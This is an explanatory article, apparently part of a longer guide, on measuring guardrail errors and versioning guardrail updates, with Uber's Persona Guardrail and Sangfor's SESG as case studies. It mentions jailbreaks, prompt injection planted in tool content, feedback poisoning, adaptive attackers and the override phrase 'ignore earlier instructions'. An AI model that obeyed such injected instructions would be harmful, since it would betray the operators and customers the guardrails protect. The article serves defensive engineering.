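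Complaints aren't a good measure of a guardrail's errors, because a customer whose refund request was blocked may complain but someone whose jailbreak succeeded won't. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) found in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* that confirmed user reports at Pinterest correlated only weakly with how much violating content people saw.

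### Finding false blocks is easy, finding misses is not

The shop can estimate its false blocks by reading a random sample of blocked requests. If it reads 1,000 of the 14,450 and finds that 689 were legitimate, its estimate is 9,956 false blocks for the month. The 95% interval is about 9,540 to 10,370, which is precise enough for most decisions.

The shop can't find misses by reading blocked requests, because a miss is a request that the guardrail should have blocked but allowed. A random sample of 2,000 allowed requests would contain about one miss on average and would have a 36% chance of containing none. Each miss in the sample represents about 493 in the full traffic, so the shop's estimate of total misses would probably be 0, 493 or 986. The shop couldn't tell from this estimate whether last week's edit had helped.

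Stratified sampling uses the same 2,000 reviews better. The shop divides the allowed requests into bands by score and reads a larger share of the bands where misses are likelier. Suppose the guardrail blocks at 0.5 and the review goes like this:

| Score | Allowed requests | Reviewed | Misses found | Requests each review stands for | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 10,000 | 500 | 15 | 20 | 300 |
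| 0.1 to 0.3 | 75,550 | 500 | 1 | 151 | 151 |
| Below 0.1 | 900,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 900 | 0 |
| Total | 985,550 | 2,000 | 16 | | 451 |

The fifth column is essential. Without it, someone might calculate that 16 misses in 2,000 reviews is 0.8% and conclude that the guardrail misses almost 7,900 violations a month. Reweighting corrects for the fact that the shop deliberately looked where misses were common:

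estimated misses = sum over bands of (misses found ÷ requests reviewed) × requests in the band

The estimate of 451 misses is close to the true 500. If the true misses are split 300, 150 and 50 across the three bands, the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error, is about 270 misses. That is still large, but with a simple random sample it would be about 500. The review also gives the shop 16 real misses to add to its test set, instead of one.

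The estimate is weakest for the lowest band. If 0.3% of its 900,000 requests were violations, the guardrail would have missed 2,700, but a sample of 1,000 would still have about a 5% chance of containing none. A new kind of attack that the detector wrongly scores as very safe will also fall in this band, so the shop shouldn't skip it to save reviewers' time.

Gao and colleagues use the same idea to calculate a miss rate. They weight each labelled item by one divided by its chance of review, then divide the total weight of the violations that passed by the total weight of all violations. At the shop, the sample of blocked requests gives an estimate of 4,494 correct blocks, so the estimated miss rate is 451 ÷ (451 + 4,494), or 9.1%, compared with a true rate of 10%.

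Pinterest measures violating content without bands. Dobi and colleagues make each item's chance of selection proportional to its views times its risk score, plus a small constant so that every item has some chance. In production, these samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples weighted by views alone.

Sampling can favor high-scoring items too strongly. In the team's simulation, using the risk score to choose the sample narrowed the 95% interval by about 46%. Raising the score to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score, because the few low-scoring items still sampled carried very large weights.

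The method also works when the risk model gets worse, though less precisely. Degrading the scores in the simulation left the estimates within 0.3% of the truth on average but widened the interval by up to 63%. An operator whose vendor updates a detector without notice can therefore keep using its scores to choose requests for review, as long as the log records each request's actual chance of being chosen.

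### When the reviewer is wrong

Even rare reviewer mistakes matter here. In a simple random sample of 2,000 allowed requests, a reviewer who wrongly labels one legitimate request in a thousand as a violation would report about two legitimate requests as misses, alongside the one real miss.

Reweighting can make this worse, because the same reviewer would mislabel about one request in the lowest band, and that mistake would add 900 misses to an estimate that should be 500. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which used a model to find pregnancies in police crash reports, avoided a similar design because one mislabelled report with a weight above 300 could have dominated the estimate of false positives.

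Dobi and colleagues give a formula for the effect. If θ is the true share of violations, *r* the share of violations the reviewer recognizes, and *f* the share of legitimate items the reviewer wrongly labels as violations, then

measured share = *r*θ + *f*(1 − θ).

An operator who knows *r* and *f* can work backwards:

θ = (measured share − *f*) / (*r* − *f*).

This fixes the problem only if *f* is known very precisely. Suppose *r* is 90% and *f* is 0.1%. The measured share among the shop's allowed requests would be about 0.146%, and the formula would return the correct answer of 500 misses. If the shop believed that *f* was 0.12%, the formula would return about 280.

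A simpler remedy is to have a second person check every apparent miss, which in the sample above means rereading 16 messages. Dobi and colleagues do something similar when their measured rate jumps. Before accepting that the change is real, they rerun the labelling on the same items and send the violations that most affect the result to policy experts.

Most of Pinterest's labels come from a language model rather than people, which makes daily measurement affordable. The company tests the model against expert labels before using it, then keeps checking a random sample of its labels. It also saves the versions of the model, prompt and policy behind each label. If the shop did the same, it should use a different model from the one in its guardrail, because the same model might repeat the guardrail's mistakes.

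Reviewers also should not see the guardrail's score, since a high score might persuade them that a borderline message is a violation. *Contamination at the Operating Point* (2026), a study of face-recognition data, hid the scores and showed the images in random order. It also let reviewers mark an item as impossible to judge, and left those items out of the calculation. The shop could use the same label for a message that makes no sense without the rest of the conversation.

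### A shadow comparison on 100,000 requests

To evaluate a candidate version in shadow mode, an operator needs to review only the requests that one version allows and the other blocks, because switching versions would not change the outcome of the rest.

Suppose the shop runs a candidate in shadow mode on 100,000 requests. At the usual rates, 500 of them violate policy, and the active version wrongly blocks 995 requests and misses 50 violations. The candidate allows 450 requests that the active version blocks, and blocks 150 that the active version allows. The shop reviews 200 of the 450 and all of the 150.

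| Disagreement | Requests | Reviewed | Violations found | Estimated violations | Estimated legitimate requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active blocks, candidate allows | 450 | 200 | 4 | 9 | 441 |
| Active allows, candidate blocks | 150 | 150 | 20 | 20 | 130 |

Four violations in 200 is 2%, or about 9 in 450. The candidate therefore releases about 441 legitimate requests and adds 130 false blocks. It also lets through about 9 violations that the active version stopped, but catches 20 that the active version missed.

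| | Active version | Candidate |
|---|---|---|
| False blocks | 995 | 995 − 441 + 130 = 684 |
| Misses | 50 | 50 + 9 − 20 = 39 |
| All blocks | 1,445 | 1,145 |

In practice, an operator wouldn't know the 995 or the 50 without a separate review. It could still calculate the changes, about 311 fewer false blocks and 11 fewer misses, from the disagreements alone.

The number of blocks fell by 300, but this doesn't show whether the candidate is better. A candidate that made the same 995 false blocks and caught 300 fewer violations would have the same total. The disagreement rate of 0.6% doesn't show which version was right more often, either. Of the 600 disagreements, the candidate was right in about 461 and the active version in about 139.

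The fall in false blocks is clear, but the fall in misses isn't, because it depends on four violations in a sample of 200. The 95% interval for the violation rate runs from 0.55% to 5.04%. If the true rate were 5.04%, 450 requests like those sampled would contain about 23 violations, and the candidate would miss about 53 per 100,000 requests, 3 more than the active version.

The shop should therefore review more requests before it switches. The two versions would miss equally many violations if 4.4% of the released requests were violations. If another 100 reviews found violations at the same 2% rate, the upper limit would fall to about 4.3%, just below that 4.4%. The number of extra catches, 20 in this batch, could also vary between batches, so a second batch of traffic would be more useful than reading the rest of the first.

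Whether 3 extra misses would be acceptable in exchange for 311 fewer blocked customers depends on the type of violation. Three rude messages would be acceptable, but three fraudulent refunds of £400 might not be, so the reviewer should record the type of violation as well as the verdict.

In shadow mode, customers respond to the active version, not the candidate, and more reviews can't correct for this. If the active version blocks a customer's question, the customer may rephrase it three times, and the log will contain four requests where the candidate would have received only one. Counting conversations as well as requests would show how much of the apparent improvement comes from these repeats.

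The length of the logging period also matters. A shop with 1,000,000 messages a month would collect 100,000 in about three days, which might not include a weekend or a sale. Gao and colleagues ran their new model in shadow mode for three weeks before putting it into production. Of the images it checked, it passed 42% without human review, up from 20% before, and the estimated miss rate fell slightly.

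### Who may keep and read the text

All these reviews depend on stored messages, which may contain addresses, health questions and card details. A log can also identify the sender. Google Cloud's *Correlate Model Armor logs with Gemini Enterprise logs* shows how to link a filter's verdict to the identity of the user who wrote the prompt. This is useful for investigating an attack, but a reviewer who is only judging whether a block was right rarely needs the user's name.

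Some products store less by default. Cloudflare's *Log mode versus production mode* explains that the company's firewall normally logs information about a request but not the prompt. A separate log mode saves the full request in encrypted form, and the customer holds the key. It saves a request only when the firewall detects personal data, an unsafe topic or a prompt injection, so these logs can help identify false blocks but not attacks that all three detectors missed. Neither mode saves the model's answer.

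Model providers keep some customer data too, mainly to detect misuse. As of late November 2026, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may include prompts and responses, for up to 30 days by default. Approved customers can have their content excluded from those logs. The moderation endpoint keeps no customer content, so a company that wants to review its moderation decisions has to save the messages and scores itself.

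A "zero data retention" agreement limits only what the provider keeps, so it doesn't stop the customer from keeping its own logs. OpenAI expects customers to investigate alerts using information in their own systems (*Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*, 2026). However, the shop may have made a similar promise to its own customers.

Anthropic is stricter about its most capable models. Its *Covered Models* sets a default minimum retention of 30 days for prompts and answers from Claude Fable 5.2 and several other models, even when customers buy access through another cloud provider. Anthropic's reason is that some misuse becomes visible only across many requests, as when an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt hoping one will work. A provider can't find that pattern in its logs if it deletes them after each request.

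By default, automated systems review this data, and no Anthropic employee can read it. A small group of approved reviewers can get access in cases such as a safety flag, and Anthropic records each access.

Eligible customers can temporarily use the Fable models without this retention while Anthropic introduces a system that lets them keep the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts. The drawback, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, is that alerts go to the customer, who has to find people to deal with them.

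An operator that deletes messages after 30 days and draws its sample at the end of the month will lose the oldest messages before anyone reads them. It's better to draw a small sample every day and review it promptly. After deleting the text, the operator can keep the labels, scores, versions and sampling weights, which are enough to recalculate old error rates. But it can't run next year's candidate guardrail on the deleted messages.

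### CorrectGuard, for traffic nobody may read

Some operators can't let anyone read even a small sample of customers' messages. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026), a Microsoft paper from October, tests whether a second model could estimate which of a guardrail's decisions are wrong.

They define a decision as correct if it matches the true label. If *x* is the text, *y* its true label (flag or allow) and *ŷ* the guardrail's decision, the second model, called a correctness model, estimates

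P(*y* = *ŷ* | *x*, *ŷ*).

If the guardrail allows a message and the correctness model returns 0.3, the estimated chance that the message was a miss is 70%. The correctness model can be trained without access to the guardrail's internal workings, but it requires labelled examples from another source.

The team used 13 public datasets of jailbreaks, prompt injections, harmful requests and harmless text, with at most 6,000 items from each. They trained the correctness model on 12 datasets and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this until every dataset had been held out once. This imitates the move from public test data to private traffic better than a random split, in which the model would be trained on examples from every dataset.

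The study tested three guardrails: Granite Guardian 3.1 2B, Qwen3Guard 8B and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. The baseline assumed that the guardrail is always right, so its accuracy equalled the guardrail's own. The strongest correctness models were versions of GPT-5.4 that were given the text and ten labelled examples.

| Guardrail | Guardrail's accuracy | Best gain when GPT-5.4 reads the text | Gain from fingerprints |
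|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 58% | +25.8 points | +0.9 |
| Qwen3Guard | 68% | +11.2 points | −0.5 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 69% | +13.6 points | +3.1 |

The last column covers the case where even a model may not read the text. An embedding alone isn't private enough, because others have shown that much of the original text can be recovered from it. The team therefore removed personal details from each message, computed a 3,072-number embedding, kept only whether each number was positive or negative, and added random noise. A small classifier then judged the guardrail's decision from this "fingerprint", with almost no gain for two of the three guardrails.

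The gains from reading the text are large, but may be partly because GPT-5.4 is a better detector than these guardrails. If the guardrail allows a message and GPT-5.4 marks that decision as wrong, GPT-5.4 has in effect classified the message as an attack. Faulkner and colleagues compare their method with trusting every guardrail decision, not with using GPT-5.4 to classify the text directly. Direct classification is also worth trying for operators who are allowed to send private text to such a model.

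The test data also contains far more attacks than ordinary traffic does. The shop's guardrail is right on about 99% of requests, so it has much less room for improvement than one that is right on 58%. If a correctness model wrongly flagged 5% of the shop's correct decisions as errors, it would raise about 49,500 false alarms a month to find at most 10,450 real errors. With Granite Guardian, the best methods brought no improvement on two datasets. One was OpenOrca, the team's source of harmless requests and probably the closest of the 13 datasets to a shop's normal traffic.

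A correctness model can also help a system decide when not to rely on the guardrail, which is called abstention. The operator sets a minimum score, accepts decisions that score above it, and sends the rest to a stronger or more expensive automated check. The team tested this with smaller models that produce probabilities, because GPT-5.4 returned only a verdict. With the best of these models, the system could accept between 24% and 36% of each guardrail's decisions with at most 10% of the accepted decisions being wrong. With fingerprints, it could accept 14% of gpt-oss-safeguard's decisions and less than 2% of the other two guardrails'.

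Those figures come from guardrails that were wrong on about a third or more of the test items. An error rate of 10% would be a big improvement for those guardrails but disastrous for the shop. The ranking could still carry over. If the shop can recheck 20,000 decisions a month, rechecking the ones with the lowest scores should find more errors than choosing at random.

The guardrail's confidence scores can't replace a measured error rate, because they become unreliable on unfamiliar data. Even the best-calibrated model's confidence differed from its accuracy by about 20 percentage points on average. If the shop's scores averaged 90%, the guardrail's true accuracy could easily be 70%.

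Faulkner and colleagues recommend choosing the minimum score from test results rather than taking the probabilities literally. That requires labelled messages similar to the private traffic, which an operator like this shop doesn't have. The shop could ask some customers for permission to review their conversations, or have staff write realistic messages. Customers who agree may behave differently from those who don't, and attackers are unlikely to volunteer. The reviewed conversations would therefore be more useful for finding false blocks than misses.

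## Uber's Persona Guardrail: versioned rules for each agent

After finding a guardrail's mistakes, an operator has to correct the rules without causing new mistakes. Uber published its method for doing this in October 2026. Pal and colleagues explain that Uber's Persona Guardrail gives each customer-facing agent a "persona", a written description of what that agent is for. Every change to a persona goes through a fixed series of tests before it affects customers.

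### Four lists and one classifier

A persona contains four lists of "intents", which are short descriptions of kinds of message. The shop's returns agent might have these:

| | What the user asks | What the agent answers |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed | Request a refund for a damaged item; ask where an order is | Explain the refund policy; confirm a refund on the customer's own order |
| Blocked | Ask for another customer's details; try to change the agent's instructions | Reveal another customer's address; promise a refund that the policy rules out |

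One language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, checks messages for all the agents. For each check, it receives the message and the lists for that agent and that side of the conversation, then returns "allow" or "block". Adding an agent requires only writing new lists. Uber also tried fine-tuning a classifier on examples from particular agents. It did well on those agents but worse on new ones and after the rules changed, so Uber would have had to keep retraining it.

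Uber chose this model because it is fast and rarely blocks legitimate requests, accepting somewhat weaker security in return. In a test for one agent, the model approved 99–100% of legitimate requests but also 15% of a general set of attacks. A higher-capacity model approved only 7% of those attacks, but its median time was 150 milliseconds, compared with 95 for the chosen model, which was too slow for Uber. The smallest model took 81 milliseconds but approved only 49–67% of legitimate requests.

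Uber drafts an agent's allowlist by having a language model infer which requests the agent should handle from its code, tools, prompts and product requirements. The guardrail then runs in log-only mode on live traffic, and Uber adds legitimate requests that the draft left out. The blocklist starts with known types of attack. An agent's owner can also block harmless requests unrelated to the agent's job.

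Uber looks for overlapping entries because they give the classifier conflicting instructions. If the shop allowed "questions about insurance cover" and blocked "questions about medical conditions", a question about cover for asthma would match both entries, so the classifier could either allow or block it.

Separate rules for every agent take work to maintain, according to a senior IT manager at the UN cited in Le Fil IA's *Le framework de sécurité IA d'Uber encadre les agents autonomes* (2026), an AI-written summary of an InfoQ report. The manager also asks how a company could apply such rules to agents it buys from others, since it can't insert its own checks in them.

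### The PAGE benchmark

Existing benchmarks for agents don't label whether a request falls within a particular agent's job, so Uber built PAGE (Persona-Aware Guardrail Evaluation), which does. It has 2,180 messages to and from four agents, one each for office work (email, calendar and files), Slack messages, banking and travel.

| Kind of message | Number | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 1,004 | Allow |
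| Attack | 500 | Block |
| Outside the agent's job | 496 | Block |
| Mixed, with a legitimate request and a forbidden one | 180 | Depends on the operator's policy |

The hardest out-of-scope messages are 288 that would be legitimate for one of the other agents, such as a hotel booking sent to the banking agent. They are hard to detect because only the agent receiving them makes them out of scope. Most of the test messages are synthetic. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote 972, and fixed templates produced another 582, partly because the model refused to write attacks.

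The main results leave out the mixed messages. Pal and colleagues gave the same classifier five different sets of rules for the remaining 2,000:

| Rules | Accuracy | False-block rate | Miss rate | Attacks caught | Out-of-scope messages caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General description of the agent | 85.7% | 3.7% | 25.0% | 92.6% | 57.3% |
| Allowlist | 93.2% | 3.7% | 9.9% | 96.8% | 83.3% |
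| Allowlist after one revision | 95.9% | 3.6% | 4.7% | 97.0% | 93.5% |
| Blocklist alone | 71.2% | 8.7% | 49.0% | 87.2% | 14.5% |
| Allowlist and blocklist | 94.9% | 8.2% | 2.0% | 99.2% | 96.8% |

Even a general description catches most open attacks. The allowlist mainly helps with requests that are harmless but outside the agent's job. A blocklist can't catch these requests well because nobody can list everything an agent isn't for. If the shop blocked only jailbreaks and medical advice, its returns agent could still receive requests for poems and help with taxes.

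The team reviewed the first allowlist's mistakes, then revised it by narrowing intents that were too broad and clarifying the boundaries of each one. The revised allowlist caught 52 more violations and wrongly blocked one fewer message. The published rates imply that 51 of the 52 were out-of-scope messages.

Error rates varied by agent. With the revised allowlist, the guardrail wrongly blocked 6.4% of legitimate banking messages but only 0.8% of legitimate travel messages. For the Slack agent, it missed 14.4% of out-of-scope messages. An agent's owner therefore needs that agent's error rates, not just the averages.

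PAGE is also biased toward allowlists, because the team based its labels on the same allowlists that the guardrail uses. Pal and colleagues warn that in practice an allowlist often blocks legitimate requests that nobody thought to include, but PAGE can hardly measure how often this happens. If the shop starts selling travel insurance, for example, its old allowlist will block questions about insurance, and labels based on that allowlist will count those blocks as correct.

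Kachuee and colleagues let operators choose an allowlist, a blocklist, both or neither for each agent's topics, and the best choice may differ between agents.

The revised allowlist blocked 92.2% of mixed messages, which combine a legitimate request with one the agent shouldn't answer. The false-block rate is 3.6% if the operator wants these messages blocked, but 17.1% if the operator wants the legitimate part answered. A customer who asks for a kettle refund and a scone recipe in one message might get neither. The shop could reduce the harm by asking the customer to resend the refund request on its own.

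### Testing the revision on other messages

The team revised the allowlist after studying errors on PAGE and then scored it on PAGE, so the improvement could come from fitting the rules to that benchmark's messages. In an appendix, the team tests this by splitting the benchmark into halves, and separately into thirds, and scoring each version on a part they hadn't used to develop it.

| Division | Allowlist | Scored on | Accuracy | Out-of-scope messages caught |
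|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halves | Original | First half | 92.4% | 81.5% |
| Halves | Revised once | Second half | 96.0% | 93.6% |
| Thirds | Original | First third | 91.9% | 81.2% |
| Thirds | Revised once | Second third | 96.1% | 93.9% |
| Thirds | Revised twice | Last third | 96.7% | 95.8% |

The revised allowlist scored 96.0% on the second half, almost the same as its 95.9% on the full set. This is good evidence that the revision did more than fix the individual messages the team had read.

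The size of the gain is less certain, because the original and revised allowlists were scored on different halves of the messages. The original scored 93.2% on all 2,000 messages and 92.4% on the first half, so it would have scored about 94.0% on the second, assuming the two halves make up the same 2,000 messages. By that estimate, the revision improved accuracy on the second half by about 2 points rather than 3.6. Scoring both versions on that half would have measured the gain directly.

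The second revision gained another 0.6 points, or about four messages in a third of the benchmark, which could easily be chance. The twice-revised list missed fewer violations than the once-revised one (2.7% against 5.1%) but wrongly blocked more legitimate messages (3.9% against 2.7%), though the two lists were again tested on different thirds of the benchmark.

The parts may also be too similar to each other. About 17% of the 2,076 messages written for the four agents are repeats, and the templates produce many attacks with the same structure. The paper doesn't say whether the team kept repeats and close variants in the same part. If not, a revision prompted by one message could have been tested on a near-copy. The appendix therefore resolves much of the concern about tuning on the test set, but gives little evidence of how the revision would work on real customers' messages.

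### From a copy to an active version

Uber keeps the text that people edit separate from the rules that the guardrail enforces. When staff apply a persona to an agent, the system copies its four lists into a snapshot, and later edits to the persona don't change that snapshot. An update then goes through these steps, shown here for the shop's new travel insurance:

1. **Clone.** An employee copies the current persona. Customers still get the active version.
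2. **Edit.** The employee adds "Ask what travel insurance covers, including existing medical conditions" to the copy's allowed requests.
3. **Test.** The candidate has to pass on three sets of examples. The "golden" set contains clear cases that must keep working, such as the kettle refund. The adversarial set contains attacks and difficult borderline cases, where the shop could put its question about flying with a chest infection. The production set comes from live traffic.
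4. **Human review.** Someone independent checks the change and decides whether it can go ahead.
5. **Shadow mode.** The candidate judges a sample of live traffic without affecting customers, and staff study where it disagrees with the active version.
6. **Limited enforcement.** The candidate starts making real decisions in a limited rollout.
7. **Activation.** If nothing has gone wrong, it becomes the active version.
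8. **Rollback.** If a regression appears, Uber stops the rollout and keeps or restores the previous snapshot.

In the test step, the candidate has to meet preset limits for security, usefulness, reliability and latency on each of the three sets, so a high average can't make up for a failure on the golden set. Pal and colleagues don't publish those limits, how long shadow mode lasts or how much traffic the limited rollout covers, so another operator would have to choose its own.

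Uber avoids three problems by never editing a persona that an active or shadow policy uses. Suppose a shop employee edited active version 3 directly because the change was only one word. The edit would skip the tests, and log entries from before and after it would show the same version number for different rules. If the new word caused false blocks, the shop would have no untouched version 3 to restore.

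Uber also activates the same snapshot it ran in shadow mode, so it releases exactly the lists it tested. In Bedrock, by contrast, a customer who tests a version in detect mode has to create another version to start blocking.

Uber distributes each snapshot as configuration, so it can update one agent's rules without redeploying the model that all the agents share. But the snapshot doesn't contain the model, and the telemetry fields Pal and colleagues list include the policy version but not the model version. An operator copying this design should log both versions.

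### Discovery examples and validation examples

A new feature, a new kind of attack, a change in traffic or a confirmed error can start an investigation, but none automatically changes the active rules. Before anyone drafts a revision, Uber divides the examples into a discovery pool, which people use to find what to change, and validation pools, which they use to decide whether the change works.

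Suppose the shop finds that its guardrail wrongly blocks "Does your insurance cover asthma?" and adds an intent about asthma to its list. The new list could pass a test on that question even if the guardrail still blocked the same question about diabetes. The diabetes question belongs in a validation pool, where testing it can reveal that the new intent is too narrow.

Uber keeps related messages in the same pool, including near-duplicates and variants from one attack campaign. If a blocked customer rephrases a question three times, splitting the versions between pools would make the validation test too easy. Uber also limits how many examples can come from one source, which makes the feedback harder to poison.

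Even a separate validation pool becomes less useful with repeated use. If the shop tried 20 drafts on the same pool and released the one with the highest score, it would partly be choosing the draft that happened to suit those examples. It should add fresh examples regularly and reserve some for the final choice only.

Examples from live traffic also need labels. A stronger model judges each message using the agent's lists, without seeing the guardrail's decision. People then check the cases where the model and the guardrail disagree, and a sample of those where they agree.

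The sample of agreements matters because both models use the same description of the agent's job. If the shop's persona doesn't mention insurance, both may label an insurance question out of scope. A reviewer who knows that the shop now sells insurance can correct the label, but only if the question is in the sample.

### The offline proposer

A separate program, which Pal and colleagues call an offline proposer, groups the errors in the discovery pool and suggests changes to a new draft. It can't change labels, approve its own suggestions or edit the active rules.

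The shop's proposer might see 30 false blocks of questions about insurance and medical conditions and suggest allowing "any question about health". That would fix all 30 but also let through the question about flying with a chest infection. The adversarial set should catch this mistake. But if the proposer could change labels, it could make the draft pass by marking the flying question as legitimate. If it could also approve and release the draft, the mistake could reach customers before anyone had read the new rule.

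Pal and colleagues don't report how often the proposer's drafts pass the tests or how much reviewers change them. They also don't compare the drafts with ones written by people, so the paper shows how Uber limits the proposer's power but not how good the drafts are.

### Speed and production error rates

The customer waits for one check before the agent starts and another before its answer appears. Uber aims for at least 90% of the classifier's calls to finish in under 100 milliseconds.

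On one accelerator (a chip for running AI models), with loads of 5 to 50 requests a second, median latency was 19 to 25 milliseconds, and 90% of calls finished within about 61 milliseconds. The slowest 1% took longer than 100 milliseconds once the load reached 30 requests a second. These times exclude the network and the rest of the application. The medians are much lower than the 95-millisecond median in the model-selection test. Uber's new serving system cut latency by about 30%, which would explain only part of the difference.

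Much of the speed comes from reusing work on the fixed instructions and policy text, which make up about 93% of the input. The servers can process this text once and save the result, so the model then has to process only the new message and produce a single token. The shop's million messages a month, with two checks each, would average less than one call a second, which one accelerator could easily handle outside unusual peaks.

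Uber also limits each prompt to 4,096 tokens and rejects longer ones before they reach the model. The rejected prompts make up 2.1% of production traffic. The paper doesn't explain whether the application then refuses the message or lets it continue unchecked.

Pal and colleagues report a false-block rate under 1% and a false-allow rate under 2% in production. If the application refuses overlong prompts and most of them are legitimate, those refusals alone would push the false-block rate above 1%. The reported rate probably excludes those refusals, or the application handles overlong prompts another way.

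Pal and colleagues accept that rates like these need labelled or independently reviewed examples, but they don't say how many agents or messages the two rates cover, over what period, or how many decisions people reviewed. They also give no intervals and no rates for individual agents.

On PAGE, "false-allow rate" means the share of violations that the guardrail allows. If Uber uses the same definition in production, a 2% rate would mean 100 misses a month at the shop. If Uber instead means the share of allowed messages that are violations, the figure could be almost useless. Only 0.5% of the shop's messages violate policy, so a guardrail that blocked nothing would score 0.5%, well under the limit.

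By the PAGE definition, the production guardrail's miss rate would also be lower than in either published test, where it was 4.7% on PAGE and 15% on the general attacks used to choose the model. Real attacks may be easier to recognize than the test attacks, but the paper doesn't give enough detail to check.

### The shared blocklist

From their results on PAGE, Pal and colleagues conclude that a blocklist doesn't usefully complement an allowlist. Adding the blocklist caught 27 more violations but wrongly blocked 46 more legitimate messages. At those rates, the shop would catch about 136 more violations a month and wrongly block about 45,600 more legitimate requests, or roughly 336 for each extra violation.

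Yet Uber uses a shared blocklist for all its agents in production. It covers common attacks such as jailbreaks and prompt injection. Each entry applies to every agent, so a security team can respond to a new attack without rewriting the rules for each one. The blocklist also reduced missed attacks on PAGE from 15 to 4 out of 500. For a banking agent, stopping those 11 attacks could justify many false blocks.

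The production list may also be narrower than the blocklists in the test, and Uber's work on overlapping entries may prevent some false blocks. The reported false-block rate suggests that a shared list can work without blocking many customers, but Uber doesn't publish a comparison with and without it. An operator could make that comparison by running a candidate without the shared list in shadow mode and reviewing the disagreements.

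The shared list also complicates versioning. Pal and colleagues say that a snapshot copies an agent's four lists, but agents "reference" the shared blocklist. If the guardrail looks up the shared list for each decision, a new entry changes what every agent blocks, even though their snapshots stay the same. For example, an entry meant to block requests to "ignore earlier instructions" might also block a shop customer's message that says, "Please ignore my earlier message, the kettle works after all."

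If each snapshot includes a copy of the shared list, Uber can reproduce old decisions more reliably, but it must release a new snapshot for every agent before an urgent entry protects them all. The paper doesn't explain which method Uber uses. An operator could give the shared list its own version number, log that number with the agent's version, and test ordinary additions on every agent's golden set. Additions that address attacks already causing harm could follow a faster route.

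### Attacks outside the test

Persona Guardrail's tests cover users who send attacks or out-of-scope requests directly to an agent. They don't establish that it protects against instructions planted in documents or tool results, poisoned tools or memory, compromised components, or unauthorized tool calls made before the final answer. PAGE takes its four agent roles from AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, but doesn't run AgentDojo's tools or its attacks delivered through outside content.

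The shop would therefore still need a check on its payment tool to stop the £400 refund planted in a delivery note.

Attacks that build up over several messages are also outside the main test, because the guardrail judges each turn separately. The team did test attackers that could retry after a failure, using several language models with different amounts of information about the guardrail. When the most capable model had the exact list of allowed intents, the guardrail blocked over 85% of its attacks, and it blocked at least 90% in the other cases. The attacking models declined 17–71% of first attempts, so a determined person might do better. Since the intent list helped attackers most, operators should keep theirs private.

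Pal and colleagues plan to add checks that consider the whole conversation and checks on tool calls before they run. According to Le Fil IA, Uber's wider security framework checks proposed actions before they proceed and can replay recorded interactions when policies change. Uber's *ADR* describes another system, already in production, that monitors agents' activity to detect threats and prevent unsafe actions. The published error rates for Persona Guardrail don't measure how well these other systems work.

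## Sangfor's self-updating guardrail: retraining the detector from live traffic

The Chinese security company Sangfor updates its guardrail by retraining the classifier, whereas the Uber guardrail that Pal and colleagues describe changes mainly through edits to written lists. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the retraining system, SESG (Self-Evolving Safety Guardrails), which has been Sangfor's main way of updating its guardrail since April 2026.

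The guardrail is a small language model with 1.7 billion parameters. It reads a request or a single exchange and labels it harmful or harmless, with a category and a short justification. Sangfor deployed the first version, v0, on March 30, 2026. Each time a new kind of threat gets past the guardrail, SESG trains a replacement, and the published history runs to v6.

### What starts a round

SESG responds to failures caused by new jailbreak techniques and new categories of harm. A new jailbreak technique puts a known type of harmful request into a form the guardrail doesn't recognize. A request in a new category of harm uses ordinary wording, but the guardrail was not trained to treat its subject as harmful. Sangfor's security staff find new techniques in customer feedback, internal tests, research papers and online forums. They learn of new categories mainly from customer reports, for example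 when a bank reports that its guardrail allows requests for help with gambling.

SESG also looks for categories that nobody has reported. It turns each message into an embedding and measures how far the message is from the training data:

novelty = average of (1 − cosine similarity) over the ten nearest training samples

Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and lower when the texts differ in meaning. If a message's ten nearest samples have an average similarity of 0.6, its novelty score is 0.4. SESG also scores each training sample against the rest, and it keeps messages that score higher than 99% of those samples. It recalculates this threshold after every update, so a category stops looking new once the guardrail has learned it.

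Even if the shop's traffic looked like the training data, about 10,000 of its million monthly messages would pass this threshold. SESG therefore groups similar messages and shows staff only groups of 30 or more. A person then decides whether each group is a new harm, a harmless change in traffic, or noise. When the shop started selling travel insurance, questions about it could have formed such a group. A system that treated every new group as an attack would have learned to block those questions.

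Ming and colleagues don't report how many threats the novelty score found, so customers and staff may have found nearly all of them.

Once staff confirm a threat, they write a description of it, including what doesn't count as an example of it, and supply at least 30 examples. This takes about two hours. Requiring a person at this step also makes the process harder to poison. Other researchers have already poisoned the update loop of a jailbreak detector.

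### Writing and checking 4,000 samples

Three language models (GPT-5, DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5.1) then produce about 4,000 training samples, half harmful and half harmless. Most rounds have equal numbers of Chinese and English samples.

For a jailbreak technique, the models rewrite plain requests in the new form, drawing on a pool of more than 100,000 that Sangfor's staff have already labelled. Each rewritten request keeps its original label. The models rewrite harmless requests too, so the guardrail can't learn to block the form itself.

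For a new category, every harmless sample is close to the boundary between harmless and harmful. In the gambling round, these samples included requests about discouraging gambling. If they had been about cooking or travel, the guardrail could have classified them all correctly while blocking any mention of gambling.

SESG next checks the format and label of each sample. A model told only to look for harm tends to treat a betting guide and an anti-gambling warning alike, so the checking model uses rules based on the staff's description. SESG also checks the batch as a whole. For example, a new technique has to appear across all ten of Sangfor's harm categories, and 20–30% of the harmless samples have to be difficult. Samples that fail go back for repair.

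### Training on the current guardrail's mistakes

SESG trains on only some of the samples that pass. It runs the current guardrail on each sample eight times, with some randomness, and counts the sample as hard if the guardrail gets it wrong even once or has an average confidence of 0.8 or less. SESG keeps all the hard samples and adds some easy ones, half as many as the hard samples on the side that the guardrail handles better and a quarter as many on the other side.

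In the gambling round, the guardrail was worse at recognizing harmful requests. The published totals imply roughly this split:

| | Hard samples kept | Easy samples kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
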